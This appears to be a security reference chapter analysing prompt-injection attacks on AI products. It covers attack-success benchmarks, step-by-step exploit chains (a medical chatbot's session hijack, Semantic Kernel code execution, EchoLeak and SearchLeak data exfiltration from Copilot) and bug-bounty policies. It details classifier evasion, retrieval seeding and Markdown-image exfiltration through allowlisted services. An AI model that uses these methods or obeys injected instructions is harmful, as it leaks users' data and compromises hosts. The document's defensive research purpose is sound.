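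On the same scenarios, Opus 5 went from resisting about 97% of attempts to resisting 9% when the attacker was stronger. It had been more resistant than Fable 5.1 in the older figures but was less resistant against the stronger attacker, so someone using those figures to choose between the two models would have chosen the wrong one for that attacker.

The share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios broken at least once can give quite different impressions. When Anthropic turned on filters that inspect tool results before the model acts on them, the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 fell from 56.87% of attempts to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios it broke at least once fell only from 38 to 36. The filters would do little to stop an attacker who needs one success and can keep trying, though they would produce many more failed attempts for a defender to detect.

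It can also be hard to know which model a test has measured, as with Fable 5.1. In the stronger test, a safety classifier passed about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through that model. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is good evidence for Fable 5.1, but the classifier detects hacking-related content and may have passed the hardest cases to Opus 4.8. The combined rate for both models is the relevant one for users of the product.

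Anthropic considers the test harsher than real conditions because real attackers don't know the target deployment and risk detection each time they try. That is fair for many attackers, but some can practise elsewhere first. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an AI-run vending machine in its office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red attacked the live machine and met all three of its goals: it cut an item's price to $0.50, listed an expensive new item at the same price and cancelled another customer's order. Counting only completed actions like these is a stricter standard than counting a model's agreement to help. Attackers who can install a copy of an open-source application can practise in the same way.

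Academic tests of published defences agree with the Shade results. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested two prompt-based defences: Spotlighting, which marks off trusted text with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. An adaptive search beat each defence more than 95% of the time, and human testers found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues, in a separate study, got past all eight indirect-injection defences they tried, with success rates above 50%. It adds that attackers in such studies may have access to the model's internals or the defence's decisions, which outsiders attacking a commercial product often lack.

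*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to an outsider's position. Its attacker was a model-driven agent that tried to extract secrets placed in the target model's context, revising its approach over hundreds of rounds based on the target's replies. Across nine defence setups and more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's own code, which checked replies before users saw them, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Filters suit this task because the developer knows what to look for, but a fraudulent refund has no specific string for a filter to catch.

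No current model seems immune. In *FrontierBreach*, the security vendor PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider it tested, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, but its claim fits the model developers' own published results.

### Likelihood and consequence

The model mainly determines how likely an attack is to work, while the consequences depend mainly on the application. In TicketOracle, replacing GPT-5.2 with Llama 3.3 takes the attacker from no successes to 40 out of 40. With either model, a successful attack would reach the same administrative interface and delete the same record, because the application gives its tool that access regardless of which model calls it.

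The experiment demonstrates only half of this directly, because it varied the model and the prompt but never the code. The application's part follows from how TicketOracle works, with some support from the filter that held in 15,000 attacks. The two parts also overlap, since an application affects likelihood through its system prompt, who it lets write to the model and how many tries it allows them.

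It helps to report the success rate separately from the consequence of a successful attack. A success rate applies only to the model and configuration tested and the attacks known at the time, while the consequence remains until a developer changes the application. TicketOracle running on GPT-5.2 still has a tool that can delete users. That tool could become exploitable without any change to the application's code if the operator switches to a cheaper model or the provider's classifier routes the request to an older one.

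## Three chains followed from prompt to harm

Researchers have described a few chains in real products in enough detail to follow every link. Three of them end in different harms. In one, an attacker takes over an administrator's account. In another, the attacker runs code on the machine that hosts an agent. In the third, the attacker collects an employee's confidential data without running any code.

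One way to judge a link is to ask what an attacker could still do if developers fixed only that link. The attack may fail, do less harm, or need just one more click from the victim.

### A saved chat and an administrator's session

In June 2026 the security company Quarkslab described how its testers had gone from an ordinary account to an administrator's on a customer's production system. To protect the customer, it demonstrated the attack on a laboratory copy, a mock medical assistant named FailMed AI. The original model was no longer available, so Quarkslab reproduced the findings with a custom one. The copy shows how the steps of the attack connect, but not how readily the original model complied.

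The application let the testers send many prompts. They ran a ready-made set of attacks with Spikee, a tool that sends prompts and analyses the replies, and noticed that the assistant would put an image in its reply when told to, which the chat page then displayed. They then had the assistant repeat a tag containing a script, and the script ran in their own conversation.

So far the testers could attack only themselves, but two ordinary web flaws let them target other users and steal their session cookies. Conversations had predictable addresses, and the server returned any conversation to any logged-in user without checking who owned it. The session cookie, which proves to the server that a browser belongs to a logged-in user, lacked the HttpOnly setting that hides a cookie from scripts.

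| Link | What it gives the attacker alone | What it supplies to the next link | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model repeats markup on request | Odd text in the attacker's own chat | A saved reply containing a script | The assistant writes only medical answers |
| The page treats replies as active HTML | A script in the attacker's own browser | A script that runs wherever the reply appears | Model output is safe to display |
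| Any logged-in user can open any conversation | Other people's medical conversations | A way to bring the reply to an administrator | Nobody will open an address the site never shows them |
| Scripts can read the session cookie | Nothing, without a script | The administrator's session, on the attacker's machine | Only the site's own scripts run in its pages |

An attacker would save the hostile reply in one of their own conversations and send the conversation's address to an administrator. When the administrator opened it, the script would send the administrator's cookie to the attacker, who could then use the site as that administrator. The missing ownership check is an insecure direct object reference, a flaw that usually lets an attacker open a victim's record but here lets the victim open the attacker's.

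Saving the reply also means that the attack's success rate hardly matters. The model doesn't run again when the administrator opens the page, so an attacker can try hundreds of times in private and send only the attempt that worked. A model that complies once in a hundred tries protects the administrator little better than one that always complies.

If the model never repeated markup, the takeover would fail, unless the page also displayed users' own messages as HTML, in which case the attacker wouldn't need the model. Either way, any user could still read other people's medical conversations, because that flaw doesn't involve the model.

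Encoding the replies would stop the script without relying on the model to refuse, and Quarkslab calls this the most important fix. The fix also has to cover images. The testers found that a prompt could make the assistant put a summary of the patient's medical data in an image address, so that loading the image would send the summary to an attacker's server. The attacker would have to trick the patient into submitting that prompt, but the attack needs no script, so a filter that removed only scripts would not stop it.

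Hiding the cookie from scripts would stop the attacker from copying the session to another machine, but the script would still run in the administrator's page. From there it could probably send requests that the server would accept as the administrator's, for example to create a new account. The attacker would mainly have less time to act. The sample token in Quarkslab's article is valid for eight hours, so a stolen copy can keep working for most of a working day after the administrator's visit ends.

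An ownership check would close the privacy leak and stop the attacker from sending the conversation to a doctor or another patient. It might not protect administrators. Quarkslab mentions that an administrator might review flagged conversations, and a correct check would let that administrator open them. The attacker would then only need to get the conversation flagged.

### A search value that becomes code

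Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents. In May 2026 Microsoft explained two flaws in it that could let injected text run code on the machine hosting an agent. Each has a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly recorded vulnerability. CVE-2026-26030 is in the framework's Python version, and Microsoft found CVE-2026-25592 in the .NET version. They form separate chains, so an attacker can exploit either one without the other.

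To demonstrate CVE-2026-26030, Microsoft's researchers built an agent that finds hotels. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls a search function with "Paris" as the city. The framework puts that value in quotation marks inside a line of Python that checks whether each record's city matches, then runs the line. An attacker can therefore add code by including a closing quotation mark in the value, as in SQL injection. A tester could probably reveal the flaw by searching for hotels in L'Aquila, since the apostrophe would end the value early and cause an error.

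The framework's developers had foreseen the danger and put a validator in front of the evaluation. It accepted only a lambda, a small function written as a single expression. It rejected any expression containing a name on a list of dangerous operations, and it removed Python's built-in functions before running the rest. The researchers got past all three protections:

- They kept their code inside a valid lambda, so the structure passed.
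- They used several names that the list didn't include.
- They began with an ordinary Python value instead of a built-in function, and followed the relationships between Python's classes until they reached the part of the language that loads other modules.

From there they could run a system command, which they proved by opening the calculator on the host. Microsoft also points out that the validator never examined names written in square brackets, so even a listed name could have passed in that form, though the attack worked without this gap.

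The attack worked only if the attacker could influence the agent's input and the agent's search plugin used the In-Memory Vector Store with its default filter. That store keeps records in memory and finds the ones closest in meaning to a query. MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) lists 1.39.4 as the fixed version and advises anyone who can't upgrade to avoid using the store in production.

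Prompt injection alone only lets the attacker make a hotel search fail or return misleading results. But it also lets the attacker choose the value passed to the filter, whose developers assumed it would be a city name. The filter makes that value part of a program, and the validator lets the program run because its developers assumed they could list everything dangerous in Python. The program then has whatever access the agent's process has on the host.

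### A file function exposed by mistake

CVE-2026-25592 affects a plugin that lets an agent run Python in a sandbox on Microsoft's cloud, isolated from the host machine where the agent runs. The sandbox is meant to run code, so an attacker who triggers code execution there gets only a file inside the sandbox. Two helper functions on the host move files in and out.

In the .NET version, the download helper had a label that offered it to the model as a tool. The model could then choose where on the host to save a downloaded file, and no code checked the location. A missing check does less harm when only the developer's own code calls the function. Like Hardy's compiler, the helper became dangerous because of a permission, in this case the label that let the model call it.

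Microsoft describes an attack in two tool calls. Injected text first has the model write a malicious script in the sandbox. It then has the model use the exposed helper to download the script to the host's Windows Startup folder, and Windows runs the script the next time somebody signs in. An application was vulnerable if it used the plugin with a .NET version older than 1.71.0 and let an attacker's text reach the model. Running the script this way also requires a Windows host that people sign in to, though on another system, an attacker could look for a different file that runs automatically.

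The upload helper had the opposite problem, in Python as well as .NET. It accepted any path on the host, so an attacker could use injected text to copy private keys or credentials into the sandbox. The Python flaw probably explains why OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026) describes a .NET flaw but lists the Python package as affected before version 1.39.3. A Python team that read only the description might wrongly conclude that it was safe.

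The table applies the removal test to both flaws.

| Flaw | Link removed | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Search filter | The model never passes on a hostile value | Code execution, if the application accepts filter text directly from users |
| Search filter | The value can no longer become code | A misleading search result |
| Search filter | The validator's known gaps | None known, until somebody finds another gap |
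| File function | The model ignores injected instructions | None through the model, but a developer's own code could still pass an unsafe path |
| File function | The model can no longer call the download helper | Code in the sandbox, and theft of host files through the upload helper |
| File function | Downloads can go only to approved folders | Unwanted files in those folders |
| File function | The Startup folder no longer runs programs | Writing or overwriting files elsewhere on the host |

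The table's first row comes from Microsoft's March 2026 advisory on the search flaw. The advisory never mentions a model and describes an attacker who sends a crafted value directly to an application that accepts filter text from users over the network. Even a model that nobody could fool would not stop this attack, because the value doesn't pass through one.

Removing the label from the download helper broke the download route, but the upload route needed its own protection. Microsoft credits the removal with breaking the whole attack. MITRE's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026) suggests, as a stopgap for both helpers, adding a filter to the application that checks the file path before either function runs.

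### Microsoft's defence of the model

Microsoft argues that both flaws lay in the framework and tools that trusted the model's output. The model itself worked as designed, turning language into structured tool calls. Microsoft concludes that developers should treat any tool parameter a model can influence as though an attacker controlled it.

The advisory on direct filter text supports this argument for the search flaw, since the same code is exploitable without a model. The repairs also support it, because Microsoft changed the framework, not the models. The argument is also easier to believe from Microsoft than from a company that sold only models, because it blames Microsoft's own software.

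It is less convincing as a description of the model's behaviour. The hotel agent's operator wanted the model to supply a city and got a program, which makes this a model weakness too. Microsoft has released the agent as a practice exercise in which players must get past its natural-language defences before they reach the filter. Those defences would be pointless if passing the hostile value were correct behaviour. The description is even less convincing when the instruction comes from a document, because a user who asks for a summary has not asked for a file in the Startup folder. It seems fairer to say that the model was unreliable in a well-known way, and that the framework gave its output powers that only reliable output should have.

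### EchoLeak: an email that carries data out

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the company's mail, files and chats for relevant passages and adding them to the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Outsiders can't open Copilot, but they can email an employee. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs reported to Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot send confidential data to an outsider. They called the attack EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

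*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) later analysed the attack from public material without reproducing it. The chain had to get through several defences in turn.

1. Microsoft ran a classifier to catch prompt injection in incoming content. The researchers addressed their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let the email through.
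2. Copilot had to retrieve the email when the employee asked about something else. A RAG system typically compares a numerical representation of the question, called an embedding, with those of the stored passages, so a short email matches few questions. The researchers wrote a long one, with sections on subjects employees often ask about, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each.
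3. The instructions told the model to take the most sensitive information it could see and put it in a web address. Copilot removed ordinary links to outside sites from its answers. But Markdown, the simple notation Copilot uses for formatting, also lets a writer put the address on a separate line, and the filter missed that form.
4. The same form works for images, which a browser loads without a click. Copilot's page had a content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load images, and the attacker's domain wasn't on it. A Microsoft Teams service was, and that service would fetch any address passed to it. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the secret in the address.

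The email also asked its "recipient" never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, so Copilot's answer didn't cite it as a source.

The researchers had considered a subtler way to match more questions. When they tested one of OpenAI's embedding models, changing random characters in a text reduced its similarity to the original, sometimes to 0.7, which is lower than the similarity between greeting-card messages and the philosophy of science. A language model could presumably still read the altered text. But they didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so they chose the headings, which worked well enough.

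| Link | What it gives the attacker alone | What it supplies to the next link | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier passes the email | A message in the inbox | Instructions that Copilot can find | Hostile instructions look as if somebody wrote them for an AI |
| Copilot retrieves it beside internal data | Some influence over an answer | Instructions and secrets in the same prompt | An outsider's email can safely sit beside company files |
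| The model puts a secret in an address | An odd answer that only the employee sees | An address that carries data | The model will treat the email as something to read, not obey |
| The link filter misses one notation | A link that the employee might click | An image that the browser tries to load | The filter recognises every way to write a link |
| Teams fetches outside addresses | A relay with no secrets to send | A route to the attacker's server | An approved domain sends data nowhere else |

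"Zero-click" means that the employee does not have to open the email or click anything, but they still have to ask Copilot a question that retrieves the email. Ravia says that the chain could leak anything in the model's context, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched. In the discoverers' version, the instructions select from material already in that context, so an attacker would learn more from an employee who asked about salaries than from one who asked about the canteen. Reddy and Gujral go further and describe the email as making Copilot access internal files.

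Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click vulnerability of its kind in a major AI application. Willison (2025) describes it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The two descriptions are compatible because the basic method was familiar, but the researchers added a way to get past several defences at once without requiring the victim to do anything unusual.

### What one repair would have left

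Fixing any of the first three links in the chain would have stopped this email from leaking the data, but each fix is hard to make complete. Attackers can reword an email until it gets past a classifier. Keeping outsiders' emails away from internal data would be more dependable, but it would rule out answers that need both. A model that always ignored instructions in emails would also have stopped EchoLeak, but nobody has built one.

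Repairing the link filter would have kept the data inside the company. The attacker could still have influenced the answer, perhaps by planting false information in it, and Copilot would have left out the source. Without the Teams service, the browser would have refused to load the image, but two weaker attacks would have remained. The researchers had found a SharePoint address that relayed requests in the same way if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The attacker could also have shown the employee a link, which the policy on images doesn't govern, and hoped for a click.

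Reddy and Gujral's own table matches eight defences to the steps of the attack. The defences it lists as stopping the automatic leak include a strict image policy and a list of permitted addresses, but not the separation of trusted from untrusted text. Yet their text says that such separation could have blocked EchoLeak. The table probably treats each step in isolation. Separating the text doesn't stop a browser from loading an image, although it might prevent the image from appearing. A note under the table refers to tests, but the paper's limitations section says that they ran no experiments. The table is a reasonable guide to where each defence acts, but it isn't evidence of how well any of them works.

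### SearchLeak: the same exit a year later

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 15, 2026) describes another way to make Copilot send out data, through its enterprise search page. The attacker needed only one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contained a search query, which Copilot treated as instructions and ran as soon as the page opened.

Those instructions had Copilot find an email and put its title in the address of an image. Microsoft tried to prevent this by wrapping the finished answer so that the browser would show any markup as plain text. But Copilot displays its answer while it is still writing, and the browser requested the image before the answer was wrapped. The content security policy would have blocked a direct request to the attacker's domain, so the image address pointed to Bing's search-by-image service. Bing's server then fetched the picture from the attacker's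 server, using an address that contained the stolen title.

EchoLeak and SearchLeak send data out by nearly the same route, through a Microsoft service on the approved list that would fetch an address for anyone. With EchoLeak, the attacker waits for the user to ask a suitable question and takes what Copilot has already gathered. With SearchLeak, the attacker chooses what Copilot searches for, but the user has to click a link. Varonis demonstrated the theft of an email title with SearchLeak. It bases its wider claims, which include stolen files and account takeovers, on what Copilot can search and on the security codes that companies often put in email titles. Those claims are plausible, and the theft of a login code would be serious by itself, but they go beyond what Varonis demonstrated.

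According to Varonis, the attack fails if any one of its three parts is removed. Without the query that acts as a prompt, the attacker can't put markup in the answer. Without the delay in the wrapping, the markup does nothing, and without Bing's fetch, the policy blocks the request. Removing one part stops this attack, but the others can still be dangerous. An email can replace the search link as the way in, as EchoLeak had already shown, and another service can replace Bing as the way out.

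In its advisory for SearchLeak, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), Microsoft said on June 4 that it had fully mitigated the flaw. On December 3 the EchoLeak team, now part of Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot under the name ReLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, one of them again used an email, a Markdown image and a fetch by Bing, and Microsoft didn't patch it until November 15. So after two rounds of repairs, an attacker could still build a chain from the same kinds of parts. This doesn't prove that the June repair was incomplete, because the attack may have used a different part of Bing.

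The other two ReLeak attacks did not use the browser. In one, Copilot created a document containing the attacker's address, and a Microsoft background service visited the address while processing the file. In the other, Python code in Copilot's supposedly isolated sandbox sent the data out directly, so this attack, unlike EchoLeak, ran code. The researchers disguised their instructions much as the first email had. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) quotes them as saying that Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed the same request when they presented it as a routine business requirement.

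### Common features and known attacks

In every case, a component gave text from a model a power that the attacker lacked. The remaining details vary a good deal.

| | Medical assistant | Semantic Kernel | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where researchers showed it | A customer's live system, then a laboratory copy | Microsoft's own demonstrations | Microsoft's live service | Microsoft's live service |
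| What the victim does | Opens a link | Nothing for the search flaw; signs in for the file flaw | Asks Copilot an ordinary question | Clicks a link |
| Authority the attacker borrows | An administrator's session | The agent's process on the host | The employee's access to company data | The employee's access to company data |
| Main harm | Takeover of the platform | Code running on the host | Data leaves the company | Data leaves the company |

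Microsoft had already put defences in front of the search filter and Copilot's answers. The validator recognised only some dangerous names, the link filter caught only one way of writing a link, and the wrapping recognised markup but acted too late. The medical assistant had no effective check on its replies. A tester who finds a defence at a sink therefore still has to check which forms of output it covers and whether it acts before the output takes effect.

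The cases also differ in how much they depend on the model. EchoLeak needed Copilot's model, because the email had no other way to reach the company's files. The medical takeover, as Quarkslab carried it out, needed the model to write the script, but the leak of other people's conversations did not require the model. An attacker could exploit Semantic Kernel's search filter without a model if the application accepted filter text from users.

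A model more resistant to malicious prompts would do more to protect Copilot's users than the medical assistant's administrators. The attacker in the medical case can see when an attempt fails and retry until one works. EchoLeak's attacker sends an email and sees nothing unless the attack works, perhaps weeks later, in a conversation that somebody else started. However, that attacker can send the email to many people.

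Researchers found and demonstrated all of these chains, and there is no public evidence that attackers have used any of them. Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak affected no customers, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) still listed exploitation as "none" in November 2026, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA had made that assessment three days after the flaw became public. Microsoft's advisory for SearchLeak marks it as not exploited, and Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak.

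These statements are somewhat credible because Microsoft runs Copilot and can search its own logs. It can't do the same for Semantic Kernel, which other companies install on their own machines. CISA recorded no exploitation of either flaw in February 2026, and Microsoft rated exploitation of the search flaw as unlikely in its March advisory. Since then, a working exploit for that flaw has appeared on GitHub. Wiz, a cloud security company, found no confirmed attacks with it, but an attack on a privately run agent might go unnoticed. Microsoft published search queries so that operators could look for signs of an attack, such as an agent's process starting a command shell. Quarkslab doesn't say whether anyone had used the medical chain before its testers did.

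## Deciding whether a model weakness alone deserves a report

In each of those chains, the researchers could name the component that turned the model's output into harm. Many finders have only a prompt that reliably makes a model do something its operator forbade, and they know of no application where this hurts anyone. Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, have had to decide what such a finding is worth. Their rules are also evidence about whether a model weakness matters only when a downstream system trusts the model's output, since a company that accepted this claim would have no reason to pay for a weakness alone.

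### What Google pays for

Google opened a reward programme for its AI products in October 2025. The programme covers flaws in which interaction with a generative model is an integral part, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its developer's restrictions. An alignment issue is behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions, whether or not anybody attacked the model.

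Google's reward programme doesn't pay for prompt injection alone, but it does pay for reports in which the manipulated model harms someone other than the finder. For example, an instruction hidden in an email would qualify if it made an assistant delete the recipient's files, but not if it only made the assistant write something rude.

| Category | What the attacker has to achieve |
|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Change a victim's account or data |
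| Sensitive data exfiltration | Get a victim's sensitive information out without their approval |
| Phishing enablement | Plant lasting HTML on a Google site that other users see without a "user-generated content" warning |
| Model theft | Extract complete, confidential model parameters |
| Context manipulation | Make a lasting change to the material a victim's AI works from |
| Access control bypass | Reach data that is off limits, though not sensitive |
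| Unauthorised use | Turn on server-side features without permission |
| Cross-user denial of service | Persistently block other people's use of an AI product |

Google pays up to $20,000 for a rogue action in a flagship product, such as Search or the Gemini apps, and up to $15,000 in a standard one, such as AI Studio. Theft of sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either type of product. Bonuses for quality and novelty can raise a single reward to $30,000. Model theft earns at most $5,000 (McDade, 2025, *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*). The lowest reward is $100, for denial of service in a standard product (Miliani, 2025, *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program*).

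Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, give a practical reason for reporting content problems through Google's in-product feedback tools instead. These tools record the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. A year earlier, Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks: they typically affect only the user's own session, duplicates are hard to identify, and any model may have infinitely many.

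Only the first of those reasons concerns harm. The other two are about how hard it is to run a programme that rewards the first person to report each bug. Google also acknowledged that jailbreaks have real, negative effects, so the exclusion is a decision about who should handle them and is little evidence that they don't matter.

Google's original rules came closer to the claim at issue, but applied it only to some model flaws. Google (2023) counted a hidden trigger in a model, or training data that an attacker had tampered with, only when the model's output changed a victim's account or data. It counted the theft of a confidential model's exact weights (the numbers that training produces) and the extraction of private training data without that condition.

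The changes Google announced in 2026 mostly concern the volume of reports. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* confirms the separate AI programme and the addition of AI features to the Chrome browser's programme, but does not mention any change to the exclusions. Under *Expanding Transparency*, Google will automatically publish fixed reports that were submitted on or after December 1, 2026 and earned $10,000 or more in its main programme. If these include AI cases, finders will be able to see which chains Google accepted.

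### OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft

The other three companies set roughly the same boundary, but they differ in what they offer people whose findings fall outside it.

| Company | What its public programme pays for | What it excludes | Where a model-only finding can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hijacking a victim's agent, other harmful agent actions, leaks of proprietary information | Jailbreaks and general policy bypasses | Private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risk |
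| Anthropic | Flaws in its infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | A dedicated email address, or a private programme for universal jailbreaks |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Flaws with a demonstrable effect on customers' security | Injection that affects only the attacker, leaks of the system prompt, content issues | The same reporting portal, under "AI derived harm" |

OpenAI (2026) introduced its Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that pose a real risk but don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. It runs alongside the company's security programme, and staff can move reports between the two. To qualify, an attack that hijacks somebody else's agent must work at least 50% of the time. OpenAI may also pay for a flaw outside the listed categories if it leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix.

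The 50% threshold is hard to defend as a measure of danger. An email that hijacks one assistant in fifty falls far below it, but an attacker who can send that email to many people, or retry in private as with the medical assistant, may need only one success.

The threshold makes more sense as a limit on the work of checking reports. If an attack works half the time, someone checking the report has a 97% chance of seeing it succeed within five independent tries. An attack that works 1% of the time could take hundreds. Google's reviewers say that when they can't reproduce a report, they don't know whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the behaviour happens only once in a hundred times.

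*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for a much lower threshold, perhaps a single case. It also quotes a softer rule from the programme's page, under which OpenAI accepts high-impact probabilistic exploits if the finder can show they aren't a fluke. Someone who finds an exploit that rarely works but has a serious outcome should therefore still report it, with a count of every attempt. They shouldn't expect much money. When the author looked, the programme had rewarded six reports, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the programme's minimum.

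Microsoft's payouts depend heavily on the sink. Its *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer Copilot, offers up to $30,000 for code injection, up to $20,000 for server-side request forgery, and up to $8,000 for "inference manipulation", the class that includes prompt injection. A report that qualifies for several awards gets only the highest one, so a finder who traces an injection as far as running code could earn almost four times as much as one who stops at the model. Microsoft limited its separate bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product in EchoLeak and SearchLeak, to participants in a hacking event that ran from February 17 to March 18, 2026, though other findings may still qualify under its standard award policy.

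Companies treat many minor web flaws the way they treat model weaknesses. Microsoft doesn't normally pay for a redirect to another site unless it combines with a second flaw to cause something more severe. Anthropic excludes cookies that lack the HttpOnly setting, a flaw that was one link in the medical assistant's chain. But its rules let a finder put several flaws in one report when that is necessary to show the impact. By that standard, a model weakness without a sink doesn't deserve a report on its own.

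Anthropic's private programme is an exception. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a wide range of prompts, if it extracts detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. The finder doesn't have to show that any other software acts on the answers. The maximum reward is higher than the top standard amount in either Google's or Microsoft's AI programme. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in August 2024 and up to $25,000 in May 2025 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). OpenAI has run a similar private campaign, offering $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that gets a model to answer five biological questions.

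### Safety flaws and security flaws

The split between programmes follows a distinction that Microsoft's testers make. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) divides the effects of an attack into security impacts, such as stealing data or credentials, and safety impacts, such as producing hate speech or content that encourages self-harm. One technique can have either kind of impact. For example, the same wording might get a chatbot to insult its user or an agent to forward its user's mail.

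Whether a flaw depends on another component trusting the model's output doesn't determine whether it is a security flaw or a safety flaw. In its severity guidelines, Microsoft rates the theft of a confidential model as critical, the same rating it gives an injection that steals another user's data without the user clicking anything. A thief can make a working copy of a model just by collecting its answers, and no other component has to trust them. Posting hate speech to a public forum is a safety problem, but an agent does it through a tool that trusts the model's output.

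Microsoft gives security flaws a severity rating but classifies content problems only as in or out of scope for investigation. Someone who reports dangerous content therefore can't expect a severity rating to compare with that of an ordinary vulnerability.

### Testing the word "only"

Five cases test whether a model weakness can cause harm when no component acts on the output.

| Case | Does a component act on the output? | Who is harmed |
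|---|---|---|
| A model gives a person instructions for a biological weapon | No | Whoever that person attacks |
| A model recites private data from its training | No | The people the data describes |
| An attacker copies a model through its answers | No | The model's owner |
| An attacker runs up the computing bill | Not in a plain chatbot, but often in an agent | The operator, and users who can't get an answer |
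| A person follows false advice | No | That person, or somebody who depends on them |

The weapon instructions are the clearest case of harm that doesn't depend on misplaced trust in the output, because the user wants the information and may check it carefully. But how much the model adds depends on what the user could find elsewhere. Microsoft accepts reports about such content only if the information isn't readily available to the public, and OpenAI rejects reports of jailbreaks that return what a search engine would find.

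Leaks of private data need more care because they can have different causes. The first section left open the case of a chatbot that reveals one customer's confidential details to another. If the model learned the details in training and repeats them, no component has trusted its output, and the harm is done once the second customer reads them. Microsoft rates this as important, its second-highest level, when the data is confidential. If the model instead requested the customer's record from a lookup function that never checked who was asking, as in the shop's order chatbot, the lookup function trusted the model's output. A finder can often tell which happened by adding an invented customer's record to a test account and asking the chatbot about that customer, because the model can't have memorised a record that didn't exist when its developer trained it.

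Model theft is a less clear counterexample. It harms the model's owner even when no other system trusts the model's output, but it may not involve a model weakness as this reference defines one. Each answer the thief collects may be what the operator intended, and the harm comes from combining thousands of them. If the thief instead finds the weights in a badly configured storage account, Microsoft treats that as an ordinary information disclosure.

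For attacks on computing budgets, the answer depends on the application. 0DIN, a bounty programme for flaws in generative models, describes an attacker who floods a model with long, convoluted queries until it fails to answer genuine users or becomes expensive to run. The harm occurs while the model generates its output, before anything else could trust it. An agent's code, however, may call the model again whenever the output requests another step. That code trusts the output, and a cap on the number of steps would limit the loss. Bounty programmes give such flaws little weight. Anthropic and Microsoft generally exclude denial of service, and Google pays for it only when it persistently affects other users.

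When deciding whether to report false advice, it matters whether an attacker caused it. If a model invents a drug dose and a patient takes it, the harm is real, but nobody exploited anything, and all four companies treat an ordinary hallucination as a content problem at most. The planted job description that made a chatbot deny having any vacancies is a better test, because the attacker would have harmed a stranger through the model. A visitor who believed the chatbot would stop looking, even though no other component had acted on the reply.

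### What is left of the claim

Almost any harm would fit the claim if people counted as trusting systems, or if the chat page counted because it displays replies without checking them for secrets. The claim would then mean little more than that output matters when it affects somebody. Even this broad version isn't quite true, since a flood of queries costs the operator money whether or not anyone reads the answers.

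If people don't count, the claim is definite but false. The weapon instructions, the memorised data and the planted advice are all counterexamples, and so is the flooded chatbot if the attacker gets it to write far more than its operator intended.

A narrower claim about actions still holds. A model by itself only emits text, so a model weakness can change a record, run code, send a message or move money only through a component that acts on the text, and that component's permissions limit the damage. The first part is true almost by definition. The second part makes the claim useful, because a developer can use it to work out where a repair will hold whichever model the application uses. The claim doesn't cover information the model already holds, resources it uses up by running, or what people do with what they read, and the model's own behaviour matters directly in those cases.

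### Weaknesses that nobody has connected to a sink

The narrower claim doesn't settle what to do about a weakness that could become part of a chain but hasn't yet. Thousands of applications, most of them private, may use the same model, and the finder can test only a few. The provider can reduce the risk in all of them at once by retraining the model. A weakness may also appear in several companies' models. Until May 2026, Anthropic asked anyone who found a flaw affecting several AI services to report it separately to each, under its disclosure policy at the time (Anthropic, 2026).

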